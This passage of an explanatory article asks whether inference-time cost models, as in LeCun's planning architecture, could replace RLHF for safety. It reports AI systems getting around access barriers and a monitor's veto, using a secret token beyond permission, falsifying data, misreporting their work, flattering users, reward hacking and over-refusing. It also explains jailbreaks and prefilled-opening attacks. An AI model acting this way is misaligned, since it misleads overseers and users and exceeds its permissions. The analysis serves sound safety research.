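# Whether learned cost models used at inference time can replace reinforcement learning from human feedback for safety

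## What are RLHF, a cost model and planning at inference time?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Annotators compare answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training adjusts the language model to give answers that the second network scores highly. Developers use RLHF for safety, among other purposes, because it makes a model more likely to refuse a request for help with a crime. RLHF does this by changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

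Another way to get safer behaviour is to leave the model's weights unchanged and check candidate outputs or plans before anything reaches the user. A cost model is a network that predicts how harmful an output, a plan or a state of the world is. At inference time, when the finished model is in use, a system can generate several candidates, score each one with the cost model and discard those that score badly. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed an AI architecture built on this idea, which raises the question of whether learned cost models could replace RLHF for safety.

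### Why pretraining is not enough

Pretraining a language model means adjusting a network on a very large body of writing, mostly from the web, until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. To generate text, the network picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. This procedure treats a question like any other text to be continued.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, continues the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly names George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

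The same problem arises with harmful requests. If the text that usually follows such a request on the web is an answer, an answer is the most likely continuation. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

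Teaching the model to follow instructions does not fix this alone. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) started from Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions on 52,000 pairs of instructions and responses. On a test set that included prompts written to provoke harmful answers, crowdworkers judged 53% of the model's responses harmful.

### The three stages of RLHF

The standard RLHF recipe comes from Ouyang and colleagues' work at OpenAI, which produced the InstructGPT models. Those models are now historical, but later recipes built on the one behind them.

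RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is any further training that changes the weights of an already trained model, and "supervised" means that the model learns to imitate examples. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3, its pretrained model at the time, on roughly 13,000 prompts. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model the format of an assistant, but it is expensive and works poorly for qualities like harmlessness or tone, where no single answer is correct. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's textbook, note that people often find comparing two answers much easier than writing an ideal one.

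The next stage collects comparisons and trains a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an output. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number, r, instead of predicting a token.

To get from pairs to numbers, RLHF borrows a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. It takes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B to be the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

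P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%, and if A scores two points higher, it is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the answers people chose get high probabilities. The penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the chosen answer. It is 0.31 if that probability was 73%, and 1.31 if it was 27%.

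Only differences between scores matter in this formula. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of 105 and 104, so a reward of zero has no meaning of its own. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The reward model also reflects disagreements among the people whose choices it was trained on. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted those same contractors' choices with 72% accuracy and other contractors' choices with just under 70%.

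Reinforcement learning comes last. The model produces answers to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the weights in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it tries to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is the model from the supervised stage, before any training on reward. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here, it is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the tuned model makes an answer than the reference model did, averaged over the tuned model's own answers. If training has made an answer ten times likelier, the logarithm is about 2.3, so the penalty lowers that answer's reward by 0.23 when β is 0.1 and by 2.3 when β is 1. A large β therefore keeps the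 tuned model close to the reference model, while a small one lets it move further away to increase reward.

The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation. Without the penalty, Liu and colleagues explain, the language model may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses without giving better answers. This is usually called overoptimisation.

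OpenAI's contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The safety gains were smaller. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it showed no significant improvement on two benchmarks of social bias. This is less surprising given that Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in the training data when a user asked for something potentially harmful. They prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

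RLHF is now one part of post-training, which Lambert describes as a mixture of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Some developers also skip the separate reward model and train directly on the preference pairs. This simpler technique, called direct preference optimisation, solves the same optimisation problem.

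### How a cost model differs from a reward model

A single reward has to reflect both how helpful an answer is and how safe it is, and the two can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough reply is more helpful but less safe than a refusal. An annotator who has to choose the better reply must weigh helpfulness against safety, and different annotators will weigh them differently.

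Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and safety separately. The workers first labelled each response as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they had to give one overall preference. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset from an overlapping group of researchers, gave further evidence that a single score is not enough. Scores from a reward model for helpfulness had no significant correlation with the safety labels.

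Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. The cost model uses the Bradley-Terry formula with the sign reversed, so that the more harmful response of a pair gets the higher number. They then added a term that uses the safe-or-unsafe labels to push the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. With this term, a cost of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability that the response is unsafe, and a cost of −2 to 12%.

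This extra term matters more than it may seem to. Zero on a reward model's scale is arbitrary, whereas zero on this scale is the boundary between safe and unsafe, and a boundary is what one needs in order to set a limit. Take some invented scores for three answers to a question about which painkillers are dangerous in combination:

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Reward − cost | Reward − 2 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
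| Full detail, no warning | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Full answer with safety advice | 2 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| Refusal | −1 | −3 | 2 | 5 |

Reward alone favours the first answer. Choosing the highest reward among answers with a cost of zero or less selects the second. Subtracting the cost from the reward also selects the second, but if the cost is doubled before it is subtracted, the refusal scores highest. Under a limit, extra safety makes no difference once an answer's cost is low enough, whereas a fixed penalty continues to favour safer answers. Dai and colleagues found a similar pattern in training when they tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other, and moderate weights still did worse than one adjusted during training to keep the cost within its limit.

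Ideally, the limit would be a hard constraint that every response must meet. Dai and colleagues first formulated it this way, but judged it difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning and replaced it with an expected-cost constraint, which limits only the average. This is much weaker, because nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 average −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one response in ten far exceeds it.

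After three rounds of this training, the share of harmful responses fell from Alpaca's 53% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the model more helpful than before. These results come from one small model in single-turn conversations, on a test set that the team built itself. A version of the cost model trained on data from all three rounds misclassified the safety of about one response in seven, but it was still accurate enough to be useful for training.

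### Planning by model-predictive control

Planning here means searching, before acting, for the actions or outputs with the lowest predicted cost. Control engineers have a standard method for this, model-predictive control, which chemical plants and oil refineries have used since the 1980s. It requires a model that predicts how the current state will change after a given action, a cost function that scores the predicted futures, and a procedure for searching the options.

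Drivers do something like it when they overtake. Say a car is stuck behind a lorry on a country road, with another car coming the other way. The driver considers three plans for the next ten seconds. Pulling out now loses no time but would leave a gap of only one second to the oncoming car. Staying behind the lorry loses eight seconds. Waiting for the oncoming car to pass before pulling out loses five. A driver who insists on a gap of at least three seconds rejects the first plan, however much time it saves, and chooses to wait and then overtake because that loses less time than staying behind the lorry.

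The driver then carries out only the first step of that plan, easing off the accelerator for a moment, and looks again. If the oncoming car has turned off the road, the old plan is out of date and the driver makes a new one. Model-predictive control works the same way. The controller predicts the results of several action sequences, scores them, takes the first step of the best one, observes what happened and starts over. Because each round begins with a fresh observation, the controller can correct small prediction errors before they accumulate. Some errors are discovered too late to correct. For example, a driver who misjudges the oncoming car's speed may not realize it until already in the wrong lane.

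The limits in a refinery apply to quantities such as temperature and pressure, which instruments can measure. No instrument measures harm, so proposals to make AI systems safe through planning replace the engineer's formula with a learned cost model. They often also replace the equations for the plant with a learned world model, a network that predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an action.

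Planning at inference time can be simpler with language models because the candidates can be the text itself. Best-of-N sampling generates N complete answers and keeps the one with the best score. Guided decoding uses the score to influence the choice of each token as the answer is generated.

### One judge, two uses

Reinforcement learning uses a reward model to score outputs while it updates the weights. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, describes best-of-N sampling as using the same kind of score to select an output while the weights stay fixed. Cost models can also be used without updating the weights. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the reward-and-cost formulation of Safe RLHF to a frozen model, using a small set of prompts to work out how heavily the cost should count.

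In the painkiller example, fine-tuning uses the scores of the three answers to update the model so that the second kind of answer becomes a little more likely. After many such updates, the developer can remove the judge and the model will still tend to give that kind of answer. When the judge is used at inference time instead, it selects the second answer but the model doesn't change. The model may well produce the first answer again for the next user who asks, and the judge will have to reject it again.

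Retraining is expensive, and Chittepu and colleagues note that developers may have to repeat it for new applications, user groups or safety requirements, whereas a limit on a separate cost model is easy to change. However, every request requires extra computation, and anyone who obtains the weights without the judge has the unprotected model. Selection is also limited to the answers that the model generates, so if all the candidates are dangerous, the judge can only block them.

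A developer can use the same cost model both in fine-tuning and at inference time, so claiming that inference-time use can replace RLHF is much stronger than claiming that it can supplement RLHF. Dai and colleagues achieved their result entirely through fine-tuning, but wrote that checks before and after generation were also warranted.

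## What is the proposal, and what is claimed for it?

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put the idea most directly on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He described a dialogue system built around a network that scores answers, giving zero if an answer suits the question and a higher number if it doesn't. The system would search for the answer with the lowest score. He said developers already have such a network, because the reward model in RLHF is "basically exactly what this is". They use it to fine-tune the language model, but he thought it would be "much more efficient to use it for planning".

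LeCun's proposal therefore keeps the human feedback and drops only the fine-tuning that follows it. When Fridman asked why RLHF had worked so well, LeCun credited the feedback and said there are many ways to use it. People would still have to compare answers or label harms to train the cost model.

He would also train the judge differently. RLHF trains a reward model on pairs, so it needs bad answers as well as good ones, and LeCun objects that the number of bad answers required is gigantic. He prefers methods that limit how many answers can have a low cost, so that lowering the cost of good examples raises it everywhere else. An unfamiliar answer would then get a high cost by default, which is a sensible way for a safety judge to err. But in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture he gave at Harvard that month, LeCun (2024) still listed learning the cost modules among the problems to solve.

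### The 2022 architecture

The planner comes from an earlier position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), which describes an agent made of connected modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes sequences of actions, a world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores those states. The agent also has a short-term memory and a configurator, which adjusts the other modules to the task.

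The cost module adds two parts together:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Here s is a state of the world. IC is the intrinsic cost, which the designers hard-wire, and TC is the trainable cost, or critic, which the agent learns. Each part is a weighted sum of smaller costs:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

For a robot, the intrinsic costs might cover dangerous heat, excessive force or a low battery. LeCun also suggests social drives, such as finding human pain unpleasant. Meta AI's own summary, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, adds violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. The configurator sets the weights u and v.

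The agent can act in two ways, which LeCun compares to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast "System 1" and slow "System 2". In Mode-1, a policy network turns the current state directly into an action, without predicting or scoring anything. In Mode-2, the agent plans. Imagine a home robot that has to carry a kettle of hot water to the table while a child plays on the kitchen floor. A Mode-2 episode has seven steps:

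1. **Perception.** The robot estimates where the kettle, the child and the table are, and the cost module scores the present state.
2. **Action proposal.** The actor proposes a sequence of movements, such as walking straight to the table.
3. **Simulation.** The world model predicts the state after each movement.
4. **Evaluation.** The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores.
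5. **Planning.** The actor looks for a sequence with a lower total, which may mean repeating the previous three steps many times. If the modules are smooth mathematical functions, the robot can calculate how a small change to each movement would affect the total and adjust the movements accordingly. Otherwise it can use a method such as tree search.
6. **Acting.** The robot makes the first movement, or the first few, and starts again from perception.
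7. **Memory.** It stores the states and their costs, so that it can train the critic later.

This is model-predictive control, as LeCun acknowledges, except that the agent learns its world model and cost function.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one cost measures distance from the table and another adds 5 whenever the robot carries hot water close to the child. The direct route has distance costs of 2, 1 and 0 over three steps but passes close to the child once, so its total is 8. A detour that stays clear of the child has distance costs of 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 6, so the robot takes the detour. But if the configurator halves the weight on the child's safety, the direct route's total falls to 5.5 and the robot carries the hot water past the child.

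In this architecture, the designers fix the cost functions, but the weights on them can change. In the Harvard lecture, LeCun separated the task from safety more clearly. A task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, while guardrail objectives are "immutable objective terms that ensure safety" and apply to every predicted state. He left open how strictly the guardrails apply, since one of his slides has the system minimise all the objectives and another has it satisfy them. If the objectives are added together, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a guardrail, as happened with the kettle, so the claim that the system is safe by construction requires guardrails that act as limits.

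### A fixed cost and a learned judge

The critic exists because running the world model far into the future is expensive. The memory holds past states, the times at which they occurred and their intrinsic costs. To train the critic, the agent takes a stored state and looks up the intrinsic cost a little later. In the simplest version, it then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error:

(IC(state at time τ + δ) − TC(state at time τ))²

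Suppose the kettle is tilting at ten seconds, when the intrinsic cost is still zero. Two seconds later, boiling water is on the floor and the cost is 8. If the critic predicted a cost of 1 for the tilting kettle, the squared error is 49, and training moves its estimate towards 8. The robot will then avoid plans that end with a tilting kettle, even if they stop before the spill.

The critic trained this way forecasts the intrinsic cost. If the designers forgot to include some harm in that cost, the critic won't learn to predict it.

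LeCun argues that the intrinsic cost must be closed to learning and outside modification to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". A fixed cost is feasible for heat or force, but a judge of harm in open-ended language has to learn from people, as the cost model in Safe RLHF did. The 2022 architecture could include such a judge in the critic, the trainable half of the cost module. LeCun describes an agent that watches experts, infers what objective they seem to be pursuing and adds it to the critic. The judge of harm would then lack the protection that he considers essential for the intrinsic cost.

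As a compromise, a developer could train the judge first, then freeze it and install it as an intrinsic cost. This would prevent drift but also preserve the judge's mistakes, and Dai and colleagues' cost model got about one response in seven wrong. The guardrails that LeCun suggested on the Lex Fridman Podcast have the same difficulty. One was to obey humans, and another was not to obey them if doing so would hurt other humans. A system would have to learn to judge whether an instruction will hurt someone.

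LeCun also expects designers to keep correcting guardrails that turn out to be wrong, so "immutable" presumably means that the system can't change them while it is running. Even this is hard to enforce with open-source release, because anyone who can download and modify a system can delete a term from its cost function. LeCun strongly favours open-source release. In November 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026), he accused Anthropic's chief executive of exaggerating dangers to make open models illegal.

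### From planning back to weights

Mode-2 is slow, and the agent has only one world model, so it can plan for only one complex task at a time. LeCun therefore proposes training the Mode-1 policy network on the results of Mode-2 planning. Once the agent has found the best sequence of actions, it adjusts the network's weights until the network produces nearly the same actions directly. This kind of training is called distillation.

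The distilled policy can supply a first guess for Mode-2 to improve, and the cost module then still checks the plan. But the policy can also act alone, with nothing checking its actions beforehand. Any safety then depends on the policy's weights, as it does after RLHF, and the policy may not behave well in situations unlike the ones the agent planned for. If the designers tighten a guardrail, the policy's behaviour won't change until they retrain it. An agent that distils most of its behaviour to save time would lose much of what distinguishes the proposal from fine-tuning.

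### Three systems that could replace RLHF

LeCun's own version is a new architecture. In dialogue, it would encode the question, search for a low-cost abstract representation of an answer, and then use a language model to put that answer into words. He told Fridman that getting all the parts of his broader programme working together would take "at least a decade and probably much more". Success in robots would be evidence that such planners work, but a chatbot would also need a cost function that reliably measures harm in language.

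A developer who wants something sooner can steer a frozen language model with a cost model, as Chittepu and colleagues did. The simplest way to do this is best-of-N sampling, which LeCun called "incredibly wasteful" because the model has to write every candidate in full. He would rather improve a single representation step by step. This setup also has no separate world model to predict what will happen after someone reads the answer. An experiment of this kind tests whether the cost model can replace RLHF only if the frozen model has had no safety training. Otherwise it measures how much the cost model adds to that training.

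The least ambitious option is a safety filter, which checks each output or action and blocks or replaces it if the predicted harm is too high. The underlying model can be of any kind. Filters are easy to add to a model that has already had RLHF, but without RLHF they have to block far more responses. In Dai and colleagues' tests, 53% of responses were harmful before fine-tuning and 2.45% afterwards. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful responses from either model. About 0.1% of the fine-tuned model's responses would then be harmful and get through, compared with 2.65% for the original model. The original model with a filter would be about as safe as the fine-tuned model without one, but the filter would have to block half of the model's responses. A good result for a filter on a fine-tuned model is therefore little evidence of whether the fine-tuning was necessary.

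### The case for planning

LeCun's Harvard slides call for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Part of his case is an argument that ordinary language models can't be made reliable at all. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of acceptable answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is acceptable is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is acceptable 37% of the time and a 500-token answer less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable" without a major redesign.

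The formula assumes that every token carries the same independent risk and that the model can never recover from a mistake. Neither assumption is true in general. For example, a model can notice an error and correct it a sentence later. LeCun himself said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI can already prove mathematical theorems, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because one false step can ruin a proof. Fine-tuning can also reduce e.

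LeCun's argument doesn't depend on the formula. Fine-tuning makes a model tend to behave safely, but doesn't force it to do so every time, whereas a planner has to score a plan before acting on it. LeCun told Fridman that language models "are not controllable", but that a system that finds its answers by optimising an objective has to optimise it, and the objective can include guardrails.

This guarantees only that the planner will prefer actions with a low predicted cost, which is less than "safe by construction" suggests. LeCun pointed out that, even in his own architecture, the objective may differ from what the designers want and the world model may predict the wrong outcome. When Fridman asked about unintended consequences, LeCun readily agreed that there would be some. He expected no "silver bullet" and no mathematical proof of safety, and compared the work ahead to the decades that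 engineers spent making jet engines reliable.

#### Resistance to prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Jailbreaks are possible because the prompt and the training both act through next-token prediction, so a cleverly worded prompt can make a harmful continuation likely again. A separate cost module has its own weights, and a user's instructions cannot remove a term from it. 金融界 reports that in Seoul LeCun described language models as vulnerable to jailbreaks and difficult to constrain fully through fine-tuning alone. He expected objective-driven systems to do better because they would assess safety constraints before acting. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he also said at the event that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. The two remarks are compatible if fine-tuning makes dangerous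 answers rarer without ruling them out.

The argument is convincing for a cost that depends on a thermometer. It is weaker for a learned cost model that reads text, because wording can mislead that model too. An attacker usually has to get past both a fine-tuned language model and its cost model. Without RLHF, the language model may produce the harmful answer as soon as someone asks for it, which leaves the cost model as the only obstacle.

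#### Rules that can change

Chittepu and colleagues argue that a separate cost is easier to change than a model's weights. Their argument also applies to planners. LeCun came close to making it in the interview when he imagined a minimum set of guardrails that everyone would agree on, and said communities could add their own.

How much retraining this avoids depends on the change. Tightening a limit from a cost of 0 to −1 means editing one number. But a hospital that wants to ban a kind of advice the cost model has never learned to recognise needs new labels and a retrained cost model, though the language model can stay the same. LeCun also expects fine-tuning to continue. In the interview he described communities adding "fine-tuning" or "additional guardrails" to suit their values, and his Harvard slides show linguistic and cultural groups fine-tuning shared base models.

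#### Fewer samples

LeCun's oldest complaint about reinforcement learning is that it needs too many trials. In the 2022 paper, he gives the example of a self-driving car that may need thousands of trials to learn that it will skid if it takes a bend too fast. People can predict the skid from what they already know about how objects move, and an agent with a good world model could do the same. LeCun would use reinforcement learning only to correct the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted.

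This argument is strong for driving, where a failed trial may be a crash. It is weaker for chatbots, because a failed trial in RLHF is a bad response that the reward model scores and nobody has to read. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage needed no new human labels, so planning with the same reward model wouldn't reduce the number of human comparisons.

LeCun gave Fridman no figures to support "much more efficient". Planning needs extra computation for every answer, which could cancel any saving in training. In the 2022 paper, the agent distils its plans into a policy, partly to avoid that extra computation.

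### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build these systems at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs). In March 2026 the Paris-based company raised $1.03 billion in seed funding at a $3.5 billion valuation, according to Observer, from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alex LeBrun, who co-founded the health AI company Nabla, is chief executive. The company's world models use what LeCun calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of what will happen instead of every pixel of a video.

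LeCun's recent comments on safety have been mostly about today's agents. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he dismissed worries about a series of incidents, including the July hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. He said that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. If he is right, better containment would have prevented the attack whatever the agents' objectives were. But if the agents did exactly what they were asked and still broke into another company, their objective was also missing a guardrail.

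In Seoul on 12 October, he spoke about guardrails again. He conceded that building systems that check safety constraints before acting is not simple, but maintained that it is an engineering problem. 金融界 cautions that the technology is still in development and has not yet been shown to predict and plan reliably in complex real environments.

AMI Labs plans to work on industrial process control, automation, robotics, wearable devices and health care. In process control, at least, instruments can measure many of the quantities a guardrail would have to limit. A planner that keeps a chemical reactor below its maximum temperature would be an achievement for LeCun's architecture, but it would not show whether a learned cost can detect a dangerous answer.

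## What does RLHF do for safety today, and where does it fail?

RLHF is now only one part of post-training, so published safety results for current models reflect the whole process. A cost model would have to match those results before it could replace the training, though it might not have the same weaknesses.

### How much of post-training is still RLHF?

RLHF in the strict sense depends on people's comparisons, but developers now also use other kinds of feedback. With AI feedback, a language model rather than a person compares the answers, usually by applying written principles. Anthropic calls its principles a constitution, and OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. For programming and similar tasks, a developer can drop the reward model and reward code that passes tests.

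OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this mixture for the company's flagship model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach Astra to reason. It also trained Astra on a large set of examples of how the Model Spec applies to real situations, and trained it to resist attacks generated by other AI models. Training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when they came up in other tasks. OpenAI made some of the changes earlier, when it chose the pretraining data. It doesn't say how much each method contributed or how much of the training relied on people comparing answers.

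The strict definition of RLHF is too narrow for assessing LeCun's proposal. A developer who replaced every human comparison with an AI one would no longer be using RLHF in that sense, but would still be training safety into the weights. LeCun's objection applies to that kind of training whoever provides the feedback. A cost model used at inference time should therefore be compared with all the safety training that a current model receives.

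### What the training provides besides refusals

A chatbot that refuses to help with crimes is only part of what developers want. An agent that writes code or handles someone's email also has to follow instructions, admit when it couldn't do something and stay within the task it was given. OpenAI tested Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on such behaviour without the additional safeguards it uses in production:

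| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a way around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around a second model's veto on a command | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Caused one despite instructions on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The unintended outcomes in the office tasks included unauthorised purchases and leaks of private data. OpenAI deliberately made these tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

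The office tasks also allow a rough comparison between training and a change made at inference time. Telling Sol when to ask for the user's approval cut its rate of unintended outcomes by more than half. Astra did better without these instructions than Sol did with them, and adding them helped Astra only slightly. This is some evidence that current training achieves things that are hard to add afterwards, although instructions are not a cost model and Astra differs from Sol in more than its safety training.

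Training also affects whether a model is honest about its own work. OpenAI gave both models questions that would normally need a web search, but made the search tool unavailable. Sol failed to mention that it couldn't search ten times as often as Astra. It also misreported its coding work four times as often, for example by claiming to have checked something it hadn't. A judge would struggle to catch either fault without a record of what the model did, because the final answer may look exactly like one based on a real search.

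Permission is harder still to judge from text. OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and had a monitor flag serious misbehaviour, defined as actions a reasonable user would strongly object to. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. In one of these cases, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. Reading those messages would have been fine with the user's approval, so a cost model that saw only the action couldn't have scored it correctly.

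Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at a high reasoning setting, 41.1% of Astra's samples contained reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

### Refusing too little and too much

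Any refusal rate needs an over-refusal rate next to it, because a model that refuses everything is harmless but useless. Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August 2025, gave a harmless response to 98.76% of plainly harmful requests that violated the company's rules, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. Opus 4.5 reached 99.78% later that year, but it refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5.

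More recent models haven't improved on every measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests. It gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of questions about illegal drugs. As a coding and computer-use agent, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often. In June, Anthropic had found the opposite pattern in Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

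Both results look more like a shift in the boundary than an improvement in its accuracy. Lowering a cost model's limit likewise blocks more harmless answers along with more harmful ones. Only a more accurate cost model reduces both kinds of error.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and also refuses fewer harmless ones, though the company gives no percentages there. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests written to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. Roughly one in twelve of these requests still succeeded against Astra. OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring around the model, so it doesn't rely on refusals alone.

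### Flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users excessively. Its training had rewarded answers that users approved of, and people often approve of answers that praise them.

In theory, RLHF can turn a mild preference among raters into a near-constant habit in the model. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a business plan, and two replies are equally accurate but one adds praise. If 60% of people prefer the reply with praise, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a score advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose also that the reference model gives the two replies equally often. Training that fully optimises the RLHF objective with β at 0.1 then multiplies the odds of the reply with praise by e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58. The tuned model gives that reply 98% of the time, although 40% of people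 preferred the one without praise.

Developers can reduce flattery by changing what they reward, and Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. Moving the same reward model to inference time would not have this effect, because the reward model itself favors flattery. Best-of-N sampling would still pick the flattering reply whenever it was among the candidates. A separate cost model would help only if its training data treated flattery as a harm, and annotators who like praise may not label it that way.

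### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Safety training tends to affect mainly the first few tokens of an answer, a weakness that became well known through research on earlier models. A refusal usually opens with a phrase like "I can't help with that", and almost any model that has written those words will finish the refusal, so training only has to make the opening more likely.

The KL penalty encourages this shortcut. If the reference model opens with a refusal 5% of the time and training raises that to 99%, the change adds about 2.9 to the KL divergence, all of it at the start of the answer. The rest of the refusal adds little because the reference model would have written much the same words. The model also gets very little practice at recovering from a bad start. Once it refuses 99% of the time, only one answer in a hundred begins by complying, so reinforcement learning can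 rarely reward the model for stopping partway through.

If an answer begins without a refusal, the model may continue it. Anthropic still tests for this, and recorded a minor regression in Sonnet 5 when someone else had written the model's opening words. Developers can reduce the problem by training on harder cases. OpenAI reports that Astra resists attacks better over long conversations, including attacks from AI attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training.

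A cost model has an advantage here because it can score the complete answer before the user sees it, so a dangerous fifth paragraph counts against the answer even if the opening was harmless. This helps only if the cost model can detect the danger, but it doesn't depend on the language model having learned to stop.

### Safety that later training removes

Further fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. If a company fine-tunes a safe model on customer-service conversations, for example, the training rewards the model for imitating those conversations but not for continuing to refuse dangerous requests. The same weights influence both behaviours, so changing them to improve one can disturb the other. RLHF's KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it applied only during the original RLHF training.

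The company could mix safety examples into its data or add a penalty for moving away from the safe model, but someone who wants to remove the refusals will do neither. Safety training also leaves much of a model's underlying ability intact. Anthropic tested how well a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. It was more capable at this than Opus 5 and only slightly less capable than Claude Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's strongest models.

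Another advantage of a separate cost model is that its weights don't change when the language model is fine-tuned. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own servers could keep the cost model in place for every customer, but with open weights, users can leave it out. The cost model may also become less accurate if fine-tuning makes the language model write in a style that the annotators never saw.

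### Cheating that spreads

Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever behaviour earns a high score. If a programming task rewards passing tests, a model may learn to tamper with the tests when that is easier than fixing the code. This is called reward hacking. The immediate result is bad code, but researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learn to reward hack during training can also start to misbehave in other ways.

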